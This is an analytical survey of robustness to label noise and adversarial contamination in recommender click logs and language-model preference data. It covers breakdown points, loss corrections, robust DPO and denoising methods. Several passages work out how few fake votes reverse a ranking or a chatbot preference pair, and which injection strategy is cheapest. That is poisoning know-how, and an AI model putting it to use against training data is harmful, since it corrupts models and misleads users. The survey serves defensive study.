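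| What the adversary can do | Fixed answers | Randomized answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious: replace a random share of records | ε/(1 − ε) (5.3%) | half of ε/(1 − ε) (2.6%) |
| Nasty: change chosen labels only | 2ε (10%) | ε (5%) |
| Nasty: replace chosen records | 2ε (10%) | 1.5ε (7.5%) |
| The same, but the learner knows how common each situation is | 2ε (10%) | ε (5%) |

In the worst case, the minimum error of 1.5ε consists of ε from the honest data the adversary removed, all of which the learner gets wrong, and ε/2 from the false records that replaced it. Blanc shows that a trustworthy sample of situations, even without labels, is enough to lower this minimum to ε. For a recommender, that sample might be a reliable record of which items real people came across.

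Blanc considers the older lower bounds unsatisfactory, partly because the argument for them requires one situation to recur often in the data. When no situation is that common, a fixed rule can do about as well as a randomized one. This objection is fair for images or medical records, which rarely repeat exactly, but weaker for click logs, where thousands of people vote on the same item.

### Which model fits a click log?

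Class-conditional flips describe accidental taps fairly well, since each tap turns a 0 into a 1 with some small probability. They fit less well when the page layout makes some items easier to hit than others, because flip rates then need to depend on the situation. None of the models with independent flips account for mistakes with a common cause, such as the ten misleading records someone may leave in an afternoon of shopping for a nephew's birthday.

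Click farms, businesses that sell clicks from hired people or racks of phones, can add votes but can't delete honest ones, so they are closer to Huber contamination or malicious noise than to nasty noise. Neither model fits exactly, because Huber's assumes independent draws, while the accounts that Facebook caught acted in lockstep, and malicious noise lets the adversary act only at random times, while a farm chooses when to click. The closest match is probably a variant of Huber's model that Blanc and Valiant also describe, in which the adversary sees the honest sample and then adds any records it wants, up to a share ε of the total. This somewhat overstates what a farm can do, because a farm rarely sees the platform's log and has to pay for every account.

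A click farm that can only add votes may not be much weaker than one that can overwrite them. Suppose an algorithm ignores contradictory examples, so that a like and a dislike in the same situation cancel out. One fake vote can then cancel an honest vote and a second can replace it, so two added votes have the same effect as one overwritten vote. Blanc and colleagues prove that for such algorithms, the share of corrupted votes the learner can tolerate differs by at most about a factor of two between the two adversaries. For other algorithms, the difference can be arbitrarily large when the distribution of situations is fixed in advance and computing time is limited, but their example relies on a cryptographic construction that they call artificial.

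Nasty noise and strong contamination are suitable models when the attacker is an insider, or perhaps someone who gets honest reviews taken down by reporting them as abuse. For ordinary outsiders, they mostly serve as a safety margin. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) notes that every distribution Huber contamination can produce lies within a total variation distance of ε from the honest one. A guarantee that covers all distributions within that distance therefore covers Huber contamination too.

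These models fit worst when corruption affects whole users, because they all count records, while an injector usually works with accounts. A model of corrupted labels is enough if malware only flips a real person's votes, since the record of what that person looked at is still genuine. It doesn't cover a fake account, where everything is made up, including which items the account visited and when.

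The contamination share ε also depends on whether one counts accounts or clicks. If 9,900 honest accounts make 20 clicks each and 100 fake accounts make 200 each, the fake accounts are 1% of the users but produce about 9% of the clicks. An engineer could treat each account's entire history as one equally weighted record, which would bring ε back to 1%. But then a real customer with one malware-generated click among hundreds of honest ones would count as completely corrupted.

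## How much fabrication can a preference estimate bear?

Whether engineers count accounts or clicks, they need to know how large the contamination share can get before an estimate becomes useless. Statisticians often answer with the breakdown point, the smallest contamination share that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis and credits David Donoho and Peter Huber with a simpler version for finite samples. In that version, an adversary replaces k of n records with any values, and the breakdown point is k/n for the smallest k that lets the adversary make the estimate arbitrarily wrong.

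Suppose ten people watch a video for three to seven minutes each. Replacing one record with 10,000 minutes raises the average to about 1,000 minutes. If the log has no upper limit on watch time, one false record can raise the mean by any amount, even among a million records. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. If that share is 20% at each end, it drops the two highest of the ten values, so an adversary needs three false records to raise it without limit, and five to do the same to the median.

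| Estimate | Breakdown point, ten records | Very large log |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/10 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% from each end | 3/10 | 20% |
| Median | 5/10 | 50% |

Sources differ slightly on these values. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) gives the median of ten records a breakdown point of 0.4 because it counts the largest number of false records the median can tolerate, rather than the smallest number that can break it.

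The median's breakdown point of 50% is the highest possible for any estimate that shifts with the data, meaning that adding an hour to every watch time adds an hour to the estimate. To see why, suppose half of the records are around five minutes and the other half around 5,000. Either half could be the genuine one, and no single number is close to both. Without the shifting requirement, a breakdown point of 100% is easy to get. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out that an estimator that always gives the same answer has one, because it ignores the data.

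### Yes-or-no labels cannot run to infinity

A like rate is always between 0 and 1, so false votes cannot move it by more than 1. Davies and Gather's definition of breakdown assumes that errors can grow without limit, so under it a like rate never breaks down, even if every vote is fake.

One possible fix is to define breakdown as an estimate reaching the edge of its range, though *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) notes that statisticians have questioned whether this should count. The definition wouldn't help much here, because an adversary could change an item's place in a ranking by altering far fewer records than it takes to push the estimate to the edge. If 60% of people like an item, for example, reaching the edge would mean turning every dislike into a like, which takes 40% of the records.

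The estimators that protect watch times also lose their advantage on likes and dislikes. The median of a list of zeros and ones is the majority vote. If 60% of the votes are likes, the median is 1, and an adversary can move it to 0 by changing slightly more than 10% of all votes. Trimming doesn't help either, because a fake like is no more extreme than a real one. Taking 20% off each end of 600 likes and 400 dislikes leaves 400 likes and 200 dislikes, so the estimate rises from 60% to 67% even when no votes have been changed. Each changed vote also moves the trimmed rate 1.67 times as far as it moves the untrimmed rate.

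Bradley-Terry scores have no upper limit, so if A wins every recorded comparison with B, the best-fitting difference between their scores is infinite. Developers often prevent this with a penalty on large scores. Davies and Gather describe a penalized model of this general type, with k input variables and n records, whose breakdown point is typically 1 − k/n. With 20 variables and 10,000 records, that is 99.8%. This guarantees only that the scores stay finite, and a ranking from a log in which 99% of the records are fake would still be untrustworthy.

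### The largest error that fakes can force

Huber compared the breakdown point to the smallest disturbance that would make a bridge break down. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, calls the breakdown point a "very rough notion" and then discusses maximum bias, the largest error that a given share of contaminated data can cause, however much data there is.

Loh works this out for the median of normally distributed data under Huber contamination. The worst case has all the false records on one side. If they are all very high, the median moves up to the point b where the honest records below it make up half of the log:

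(1 − ε) × Φ(b) = 1/2,

where Φ(b) is the share of honest records below b. In units of the honest data's standard deviation, the median is off by 0.07 at a contamination share of 5%, by 0.43 at 25% and by 0.97 at 40%. The error becomes infinite at 50%, which is the breakdown point. No other estimate that shifts with the data has a smaller maximum bias in this setting, although estimating many quantities at once is harder.

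The calculation is simpler for a like rate. If a share p of honest users like an item, fakes that are all likes raise the observed rate by ε(1 − p), and fakes that are all dislikes lower it by εp. With p at 0.6 and a contamination share ε of 0.05, fakes can raise the rate by two percentage points or lower it by three. No method can guarantee an error below 2.6 points for every item at that contamination share, so the plain average is close to the best available estimate for votes, even though it has the worst possible breakdown point for watch times.

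### Reversing two items

Three percentage points may not sound like much, but what counts for a recommender is whether the error changes the order. Suppose that item A has a true like rate of 0.60 and item B a rate of 0.55. The log has 1,000 honest impressions of each, meaning occasions on which someone saw the item, with 600 likes for A and 550 for B. If an injector adds k fake impressions of B, all with likes, B comes first when

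(550 + k) / (1,000 + k) > 0.60, which means k > 125.

So 126 fake likes are enough to reverse this pair's ranking. They make up 11% of B's log but only 0.00126% of a log of ten million events. Knowing that just 0.01% of the whole log was fake would not show that the rankings were safe, because those 1,000 events could reverse seven pairs like this one.

If the learner treats an impression without a like as a dislike, the injector can attack with less effort by having fake accounts view A without liking it than by adding likes to B.

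| Method | False records | Share of the affected item's log |
|---|---|---|
| Add likes to B | 126 | 11.2% |
| Add impressions without likes to A | 91 | 8.3% |
| Do both equally | 51 on each item | 4.9% of each |
| Turn B's dislikes into likes | 51 | 5.1% |

The second method would probably also be harder to detect, because most platforms look for suspicious likes, and 91 people scrolling past a video looks like ordinary behavior.

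If 20% of the labels on both items flip at random, about 400 of the 2,000 are wrong, more than three times as many as in any of these attacks. But the expected rates become 0.56 for A and 0.53 for B, so A still leads. In a log this small, B would come out ahead by chance about one time in twenty. With 10,000 impressions of each item and the same like rates, the chance is less than one in ten million. The injector still needs fakes to make up 11% of B's log, which now means 1,251 of them instead of 126. For an item with little data, he needs very few.

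### Reversing one comparison

The pairs of answers used to train chatbots work similarly. Suppose that 60% of honest annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Under Huber contamination, the worst case is that all the fake votes go to B, and B wins when

(1 − ε) × 0.4 + ε > (1 − ε) × 0.6, which means ε > 1/6.

If 100 honest labels favor A over B by 60:40, adding 20 fake labels for B produces a tie, and one more puts B ahead. An adversary who can pick which existing labels to change needs to change only eleven, slightly more than 1/10 of them, to turn 60:40 into 49:51.

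With enough votes, random flips at a rate below one half weaken the measured preference but don't reverse it. At a flip rate of 20%, a 60:40 split becomes 56:44, and the difference in Bradley-Terry scores falls from 0.41 to 0.24.

More generally, if A's lead is m, the thresholds are m/(1 + m) for Huber contamination and m/2 for chosen labels.

| Honest preference | Difference in scores | Huber contamination | Chosen labels |
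|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 0.04 | 2.0% | 1% |
| 55:45 | 0.20 | 9.1% | 5% |
| 60:40 | 0.41 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 75:25 | 1.10 | 33.3% | 25% |
| 90:10 | 2.20 | 44.4% | 40% |

These are shares of the votes on this one pair. The share of fabricated votes that a preference estimate can tolerate depends almost entirely on how strongly honest people agree.

### Recovering a full set of scores

A platform with thousands of items never collects direct comparisons for most pairs, so it has to infer that A is better than C because A usually beats B and B usually beats C. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) asks when a learner can recover the true Bradley-Terry scores from such data after an adversary has corrupted it. The paper treats the comparisons as a network in which any two items that users have compared are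 linked, and each link is labeled with the fraction of comparisons that each item won. The adversary knows the true scores and all the honest data, and can add, delete or relabel links.

One example has five items, with weights of 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, and seven links between them. An item with twice the weight of another beats it two times out of three. The adversary wants to promote the first two items, so he picks false weights of 14 and 28 for them and 8, 8 and 12 for the rest. The ratios within each group stay the same, so he only has to relabel the three links between the groups and can leave the other four alone. The item that was last is now second, and all seven links fit the false weights perfectly, so no check for contradictions in the data could expose the attack.

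Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with unlimited votes on every link, a learner can recover the true scores if and only if honest links between the two groups outnumber corrupted ones for every way of dividing the items in two. On a video platform, few people may choose between a cooking video and a football video. An adversary who controls most of the comparisons between the two topics can then move every cooking video above every football video, even if there are millions of honest comparisons within each topic.

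The condition is stated in terms of links, though, and changing one link can take many votes. Suppose that each link in the five-item example has 1,000 honest votes and the adversary can only add more. He needs about 2,900 fake votes, or 29% of the final log, to match the false weights exactly. An injector who only wants to gain a place or two would need fewer, and he may not care about hiding the contradictions.

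If users compare randomly chosen pairs, and each item has enough comparisons, a learner can recover the scores as long as fewer than 1/4 of each item's links are corrupt. The threshold is 1/4 rather than 1/2 because an adversary can concentrate the corruption. If he splits the items into two equal groups, about half of each item's links cross between the groups, so he can corrupt half of those crossing links by corrupting only a quarter of the item's links.

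This threshold assumes unlimited computing time. Agarwal and colleagues also give a practical algorithm, which looks for contradictions around loops of comparisons. If A beats B two times out of three, and B beats C two times out of three, then A should beat C four times out of five. If A and C win equally often in the log, at least one of the three links must be wrong. The algorithm finds short loops, uses an optimization to pick out the most suspicious links, deletes them and fits the scores to the rest. The proof covers a much lower corruption share, never more than 1/125 of an item's links, so an item needs at least 125 links before the guarantee allows for a single corrupted one.

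In experiments, the algorithm did much better than its proof guarantees. The researchers corrupted 5% to 25% of each item's links in simulated data on 50 items and in two collections of full rankings, with 16 and 12 items. The errors of two standard methods grew steadily with the corruption. In the simulations, the new algorithm's error hardly changed until the corruption share became too large for it to filter. However, the attack cut the total weight of half the items to 2%, which is probably easier to detect than a subtler distortion.

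Agarwal and colleagues had wanted to use two other real datasets, GIF and YouTube, but both contained divisions where corrupting just one link was enough to violate the majority condition. They switched to the full rankings because these provide a comparison for every pair. The fragility of GIF and YouTube seems to me the most worrying finding in the paper for anyone with a real log, since real logs rarely contain every comparison.

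A model that counts dishonest voters may be closer to practice, because fake accounts don't attack links one at a time. In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) assume that some voters follow the Bradley-Terry model while others know everything and work together. They show that Rank Centrality, a popular method that is optimal for honest data, does badly even when a small constant fraction of the voters are malicious.

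Weaker adversaries are much easier to handle. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) also divides voters into a faithful and an adversarial group, but Agarwal and colleagues describe its adversaries as voting the reverse of the true preferences. On any one pair, this has the same effect as random flips, so the order stays the same as long as the adversaries are a minority.

### Consensus rankings and near-ties

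When people submit full rankings, the system has to combine them, often by finding the Kemeny consensus, the order that disagrees with the submitted rankings on the fewest pairs on average. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) adapts the breakdown point to this problem. Since a ranking can't be infinitely wrong, the paper replaces the single number with a function that gives, for each fraction δ of the item pairs, the smallest corruption share that can reverse at least that fraction of pairs in the consensus.

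In one of Goibert and colleagues' examples, with four items, corrupting less than 5% of the distribution of rankings reverses more than half of the pairs. The result depends heavily on how much the voters agree. If nearly everyone submits the same ranking, changing the consensus takes a large attack, but if all orders are about equally common, a small one can reverse it. If almost all voters submit one of two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighboring items, a very small attack can swap those items, though larger changes take a large one. Goibert and colleagues see this as the mechanism behind fake reviews, which let a seller get ahead of close competitors with little manipulation.

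They also prove upper and lower bounds on the function. The upper bound comes from an attack that moves votes from the consensus ranking to its exact reverse, so it applies only if enough people submitted the consensus ranking. That is plausible with four items, but with a hundred, hardly any two people would submit the same order, and we couldn't use the bound to judge how robust the consensus is.

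Their remedy is to allow ties. The method starts from the consensus and merges neighboring items when the preference between them is close to 50:50. The choice of threshold matters, because two items can each be nearly tied with a third without being nearly tied with each other. In one example, 52% of voters prefer B to C and 51% prefer C to D, but 70% prefer B to D. A rule that only merges items within ten points of an even split can therefore tie B with C or C with D, but not all three.

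In experiments with four items, merging made the result much more robust when there were close competitors, and it reduced accuracy very little. Part of the gain comes from Goibert and colleagues' main measure of damage, which doesn't count an attack that merely breaks a tie. A recommender still has to put something at the top of the screen, so a broken tie can be worth money to a seller.

One option is to show tied items in random order. In the earlier example, suppose the recommender ties any two items whose like rates are within five points. The injector then needs 286 fake likes, instead of 126, to put B clearly first. But A and B are tied before the attack, so B, the slightly worse item, appears first half the time even without fake likes.

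## How do corrections for random label errors work?

Random label errors don't target close rankings as an injector can, so an engineer who knows how often they happen can remove their average effect. The formula that turned an observed like rate of 56% back into 60% does this for a single item. But a recommender or reward model learns from millions of situations, many of which appear only once or twice in its data, so the engineer can't correct the vote totals one by one and has to build the correction into the training loss.

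### Correcting the loss with known flip rates

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to do this for any bounded loss on two labels. As before, a is the chance that a real like ends up in the log as a dislike, and b is the chance of the opposite error. Suppose that a prediction costs L(like) if the label is a like and L(dislike) if it is a dislike. The learner replaces these with

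corrected loss for a recorded like = [(1 − b) L(like) − a L(dislike)] / (1 − a − b)

corrected loss for a recorded dislike = [(1 − a) L(dislike) − b L(like)] / (1 − a − b).

If the user really likes the item, the log shows a like with probability 1 − a and a dislike with probability a. The average corrected loss is then

{(1 − a)[(1 − b) L(like) − a L(dislike)] + a[(1 − a) L(dislike) − b L(like)]} / (1 − a − b)

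= (1 − a − b) L(like) / (1 − a − b) = L(like).

The L(dislike) terms cancel and leave the loss that a clean label would have given. The same happens for a real dislike. Statisticians call a loss with this property unbiased.

For example, suppose 20% of labels flip in each direction and the model predicts a like with 90% probability. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is 0.105 for a like and 2.303 for a dislike, and the corrected losses are −0.627 and 3.035. For a user who really likes the item, the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which equals the ordinary loss for a like.

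The correction increases the loss from a recorded dislike when the learner predicts a like, so it doesn't make the learner more skeptical of labels that contradict it. The method works only because correct labels outnumber false ones and also count for more.

The corrected loss varies more from label to label, so the learner needs more data. In Natarajan and colleagues' error bound, the main sampling term is proportional to 1/(1 − a − b). In the earlier chatbot example, with flip rates of 90% and 1%, this factor is 11, and offsetting it would take about 120 times as much data.

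A guarantee that holds on average also doesn't help much with an item that has only three labels. Suppose everyone likes the item and labels flip 40% of the time. The false labels outnumber the correct ones about 35% of the time. If two of the three are dislikes, the corrected dislike rate is (0.667 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 1.33, so the learner pushes its predicted probability of a dislike as close to 1 as it can. A learner that memorized the labels would still predict a like with probability one-third. Liu proves more generally that loss correction very probably beats memorizing the noisy labels for examples that appear often, but has a substantial chance of doing worse for rare ones.

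### Estimating the rates

Two flip rates are not enough for star ratings, where a four can turn into a five or a one. The general tool is the noise-transition matrix T, a table of the chances that each true label appears in the log as each recorded label. For likes and dislikes it is:

| | Recorded like | Recorded dislike |
|---|---|---|
| **True like** | 1 − a | a |
| **True dislike** | b | 1 − b |

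With five star levels, the table T has 25 entries. Each row adds up to 1, so an engineer has to estimate 20 of them. Letting T vary with the situation would require far more estimates, so engineers usually simplify by using one T for the whole log.

A learner can correct for label errors by inverting T to get the unbiased loss, or by multiplying the model's predictions by T and comparing the result with the recorded labels. In the second method, if the model gives a like a probability of 90% and 20% of labels flip, the predicted probability of a recorded like is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This method never produces negative losses.

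Both corrections need the error rates, which may be impossible to determine from the log alone. For example, an observed like rate of 56% is consistent with a true rate of 60% and 20% of labels flipped, or a true rate of 70% and 35% flipped. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, note that the equivalent quantities in their more general setting cannot be identified without a restrictive extra condition.

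The most direct way to estimate the error rates is to ask a sample of users what they meant and count how often their answers disagree with the log. Another is to find anchor points, situations where the true label is practically certain. If nearly everyone who finishes all ten seasons of a show likes it, the share of dislikes logged for those viewers estimates a. Natarajan and colleagues instead tune the rates by training with several values and keeping whichever does best on held-out data. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) also describes methods that learn the matrix and the classifier together, or that split the matrix into two that are easier to estimate.

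Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, warn that loss correction depends heavily on an accurate estimate of the noise. The effect of an estimation error depends on how many labels flip. If 60% of people like an item and 20% of labels flip, an engineer who estimates the flip rate at 25% calculates a like rate of 62%. If 40% of labels flip and the engineer estimates 45%, the calculated like rate is 70%.

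### Losses that don't need the rate

Symmetric losses avoid the estimation problem, at least for uniform flips. A loss on two labels is symmetric if L(like) + L(dislike) is the same constant K for every prediction. If labels flip with probability η in both directions, the average loss on the noisy log is

(1 − η) × clean loss + η × (K − clean loss) = (1 − 2η) × clean loss + ηK.

A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same number. With a symmetric loss, the rule with the lowest average loss on noisy data is also the best on clean data, as long as the flip rate η is below one half. Finding this rule doesn't require knowing η. Mean absolute error is symmetric because it is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the recorded label, so the two losses always add up to 1. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, since its two losses add up to 1.39 when the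 model predicts 50% and 2.41 when it predicts 90%.

With C possible labels, the losses for all C labels must add up to a constant. Lemire Paquin and colleagues give a short proof that the guarantee then holds if every wrong label is equally likely and the error rate is below (C − 1)/C, which is 90% for ten labels.

Symmetric losses discard information that a recommender needs. If 60% of people like an item and the model gives a like probability p, the mean absolute error, which is a symmetric loss, averages 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 1. An item that 90% of people like also gets a prediction of 1, so the learner can't rank the two. Charoenphakdee and colleagues discuss this inability to recover probabilities as a limitation of symmetric losses.

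Training on pairs of items can preserve the ranking despite random label errors. The learner applies a symmetric loss to the difference in score between an item recorded as liked and one recorded as disliked. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the loss on noisy labels is then a positive multiple of the loss on clean labels, plus a constant, even if likes and dislikes are mislabeled at different, unknown rates. The proof assumes a single error rate for all liked items and a single rate for all disliked items.

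Symmetric losses can also be hard to train with. When a model gives the recorded label a probability of only 1%, cross-entropy pushes that label's score up about a hundred times as strongly as mean absolute error does. A weak push helps when the label is false, but early in training the model also gives most correct labels a low probability, so it learns slowly from them. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested this on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. The table gives accuracy on clean test images after training with no label errors or with 40% of labels randomly replaced by other classes.

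| Training loss | CIFAR-10, no errors | CIFAR-10, 40% errors | CIFAR-100, no errors | CIFAR-100, 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 77.3% | 47.8% |
| Mean absolute error | 88.8% | 84.3% | 16.7% | 7.3% |
| α-MAE | 92.6% | 88.2% | 74.0% | 65.9% |

α-MAE, one of the new losses in the paper, combines mean absolute error with a linear symmetric loss whose pull doesn't fade. It is clearly the best of the three when errors are uniform. The picture is murkier when errors favor similar classes. With 40% errors of that kind on CIFAR-100, α-MAE scored 42.0% against 45.5% for cross-entropy with one learning-rate schedule, and 65.0% against 49.1% with another. Here the schedule mattered more than the choice of loss.

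The guarantee is also about the best rule for unlimited data, not about what a neural network does with a finite log. Hu and Ma show accuracy curves for two robust losses that rise quickly and then level off or fall as the network starts to memorize false labels. (Some recommender methods use this delay to pick out suspicious labels.)

### The same correction for pairs of answers

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the unbiased loss to the training of language models. Here an error swaps the preferred and rejected answers with probability η. If L(A over B) is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair recorded as A over B, robust DPO uses

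[(1 − η) L(A over B) − η L(B over A)] / (1 − 2η).

Developers already had a simpler remedy, label smoothing, which in this setting goes by the name conservative DPO:

(1 − η) L(A over B) + η L(B over A).

Changing the minus sign to a plus has a large effect. Suppose that 60% of honest annotators prefer A and 20% of labels flip, so that 56% of the recorded votes are for A. With unlimited votes on this pair, plain DPO would learn a preference of 56% and robust DPO would recover the 60%. Label smoothing would give 53.6%, which is further from 60% than plain DPO gets, because it in effect flips another 20% of the labels. However, label smoothing is good at stopping a model from becoming extremely confident about a pair it has seen once.

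Robust DPO makes the model more confident. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, at a flip rate of η, it adds η/(1 − 2η) to the weight that plain DPO gives each pair, while label smoothing subtracts η. Plain DPO's weights lie between 0 and 1, and robust DPO adds 2 to each of them when 40% of labels are flipped. Mislabeled pairs therefore push the model in the wrong direction harder than they do under plain DPO, and the method relies on the correctly labeled majority to outweigh them. For a simplified class of models, the researchers prove that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data as plain DPO needs with clean labels, or 25 times as much at a 40% flip rate.

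The researchers tested the method by training GPT-2 large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier provided the true rating of each review, and the researchers flipped the labels on a random 40% of 10,000 training pairs. DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels. With the noisy labels, plain DPO scored 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99. The correction also helped when they trained a separate reward model on the noisy pairs. The final language model scored 0.94 with the correction, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.78 with neither.

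These conditions suited the method well because the flips were independent and the researchers kept only pairs in which one review was clearly more positive. The advantage was smaller in a test on real dialogue preferences from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, with an assumed flip rate of 10%. Robust DPO improved the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 over its starting point by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing.

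### How much random error can a reward model bear?

Reward models can tolerate a lot of random error even without a correction. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on comparisons that annotators had graded on seven levels, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". They replaced some of the labels with random draws from the seven levels and tested the resulting models on the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench. The scores are the fraction of test pairs in which the model rates the better answer higher, so guessing gives about 0.5.

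| Labels redrawn | Clear preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The second column shows what the method should produce. A random draw reverses a clear preference only three times in seven, and otherwise gives a tie or a label on the correct side. Replacing 25% of labels with random ones is therefore much milder than flipping 25% of them.

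Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at 25% noise matches the clean baseline. That is true of RM-Bench, but the RewardBench score fell by four points. This drop could be partly chance. In a companion test, they moved labels up or down by one level, which can't reverse a clear preference, and the RewardBench score was 0.808 with 75% of labels moved and 0.846 with all of them moved. The extra noise presumably didn't help, so differences of four points may be variation between runs. The drop of nearly nine points at 50% noise is harder to explain that way.

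It isn't clear whether label noise lowers scores more on hard comparisons or easy ones. With 75% of labels redrawn, the score on RewardBench's hard chat questions fell from 0.728 to 0.548, close to guessing. On RM-Bench, however, the score on hard comparisons fell only slightly, from 0.418 to 0.405, while the score on easy ones fell from 0.862 to 0.768. The noise tests covered only the paper's own seven-level method, so they don't show whether that method is more robust than training on plain A-or-B choices.

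### What the corrections assume

The guarantees for these methods depend on some version of the following assumptions:

- **Errors are independent.** One false label doesn't make another more likely, so errors average out as the log grows.
- **The error rate doesn't depend on the example.** It can differ between likes and dislikes, but not between one liked item and another.
- **The rate is known, or someone can estimate it.** Symmetric losses drop this requirement for uniform flips, provided that correct labels are in the majority.
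- **Errors don't respond to the correction.** The rate that an engineer measured before deploying it is still right afterwards.

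## How do recommender systems clean implicit feedback?

Researchers usually try to find the individual clicks that look wrong, then discard them or give them less weight, which they call denoising. Corrections based on flip rates don't suit most recommenders, because nobody knows how often people click by mistake, and the rate varies from item to item. Denoising gives less weight to labels that contradict the model, on the theory that the model is probably right about them, whereas the corrected loss gives those labels extra weight.

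### Adaptive denoising training

Most of this work builds on *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020), in which Wang and colleagues introduced adaptive denoising training. They first measured how much mistaken clicks and purchases harm recommendations. In Adressa, a log of clicks on a news site, they counted a click as a false positive if the reader left the article within ten seconds. In Amazon-book, a log of book purchases, they counted a purchase as a false positive if the buyer rated the book below three stars. They trained NeuMF, a neural-network recommender, on each full log and then again without the false positives. They also removed the false positives from the test data.

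The main measure was Recall@20, the fraction of a user's held-out items that appear in the top 20 recommendations. Training on the whole log lowered Recall@20 by 23.74% on Adressa, from 0.4040 to 0.3081, and by 9.56% on Amazon-book, from 0.0293 to 0.0265.

The team then tracked the loss of false positives and other clicks while NeuMF trained on the whole Adressa log. In the first 1,000 training steps, the false positives had a clearly higher loss. By the end, the two losses were nearly the same, because the network had memorized the false positives too. Researchers in image recognition had already reported this pattern, which is the basis of the small-loss assumption that a model fits correct labels early and wrong ones late, so a high loss marks an error.

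Wang and colleagues suggest that false positives are hard to learn because they resemble the items a user ignores. Suppose a football fan opens an opera review by accident. Other football fans have skipped such reviews, so the model initially predicts that he will too, and his click gets a high loss.

The first version of the method, the truncated loss, works as follows. At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of clicks, adds an equal number of items that the same users didn't click, and computes all the losses. It then sets the highest losses among the clicks to zero, so that these clicks have no effect on the update. The drop rate at step T is

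ε(T) = min(αT, ε_max).

This ε is a setting the engineer chooses, not the contamination share, which is usually unknown. With α = 0.00002 and ε_max = 0.2, the drop rate is 10% at step 5,000 and stays at 20% from step 10,000. It starts at zero because an untrained model's losses don't show which clicks are wrong. The cap, ε_max, limits how much data the learner loses. In the experiments, caps between 10% and 30% worked best, and performance fell sharply above 40%. The algorithm repeats the selection at every step, so a click it drops early can return later.

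The second version, the reweighted loss, keeps every click but multiplies its loss by ŷ^β, where ŷ is the predicted probability of the click. A larger β gives improbable clicks less weight. The best values of β were between 0.15 and 0.3. At β = 0.2, a click with a predicted probability of 90% keeps 98% of its weight, and one with a predicted probability of 1% keeps 40%.

On average across Adressa, Amazon-book and a set of Yelp reviews, the truncated loss improved NeuMF's scores by 13.0% relative to plain training. It improved the scores of GMF, a variant of matrix factorization, by 8.1%, and those of CDAE, a recommender that already adds random noise to its inputs to become more robust, by 5.4%. The reweighted loss improved NeuMF's scores by 14.4%, GMF's by 5.1% and CDAE's by 2.5%.

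The Adressa results are less convincing than these averages. With the truncated loss, NeuMF's Recall@20 rose only from 0.3081 to 0.3158, far below the 0.4040 it reached with clean training data. NDCG@20, which gives more credit to items near the top of the list, rose from 0.1732 to 0.1885. But *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021), which extended the work, reported 0.3159 and 0.1886 for NeuMF without any denoising, almost exactly the earlier scores with denoising. The higher baseline also reduced the estimated damage from false positives on Adressa to 21.81% for Recall@20, and from 11.77% to 3.92% for NDCG@20.

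The truncated loss is also not very precise. On Amazon-book, it eventually discarded nearly half of the false positives, but only about 10% of the clicks it discarded were false positives, twice the rate from discarding clicks at random. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing noise is worth the loss of many clean examples. But leaving out hard examples could help for some other reason, such as preventing the model from memorizing rare cases.

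### Telling hard clicks from wrong ones

A click can have a high loss and still reflect real interest. If the football fan likes opera, his click on the review looks just like the accidental one, but it is more informative than another click on a match report. Later methods use other evidence to separate the two cases.

Wang, Jose and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Recommenders through Cross-Model Agreement*, used disagreement between models to identify noisy feedback. They trained four recommenders on which films people had rated in the MovieLens-100k dataset, without showing them the ratings, then used the ratings to separate clean examples (four or five stars) from noisy ones (one or two). Any two models, even two copies of one model with different random seeds, disagreed more often about whether a user liked a film when the example was noisy. The researchers think each model fits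 different errors, while all of them fit the true preferences.

The DeCA method trains the main recommender together with a simpler one. The first part of its loss measures how well the predicted preferences explain the recorded clicks, using learned probabilities that a user clicks on an item he dislikes or doesn't click on one he would like. These probabilities are in effect flip rates that vary by user and item. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' predictions are. If the main model predicts a like with 90% probability and the simpler one with 80%, the divergence from the simpler model to the main one is 0.04. If the simpler one predicts 30%, it is 1.03. The simpler model can only fit broad patterns, so this penalty mostly corrects the main model where it has started to memorize individual clicks.

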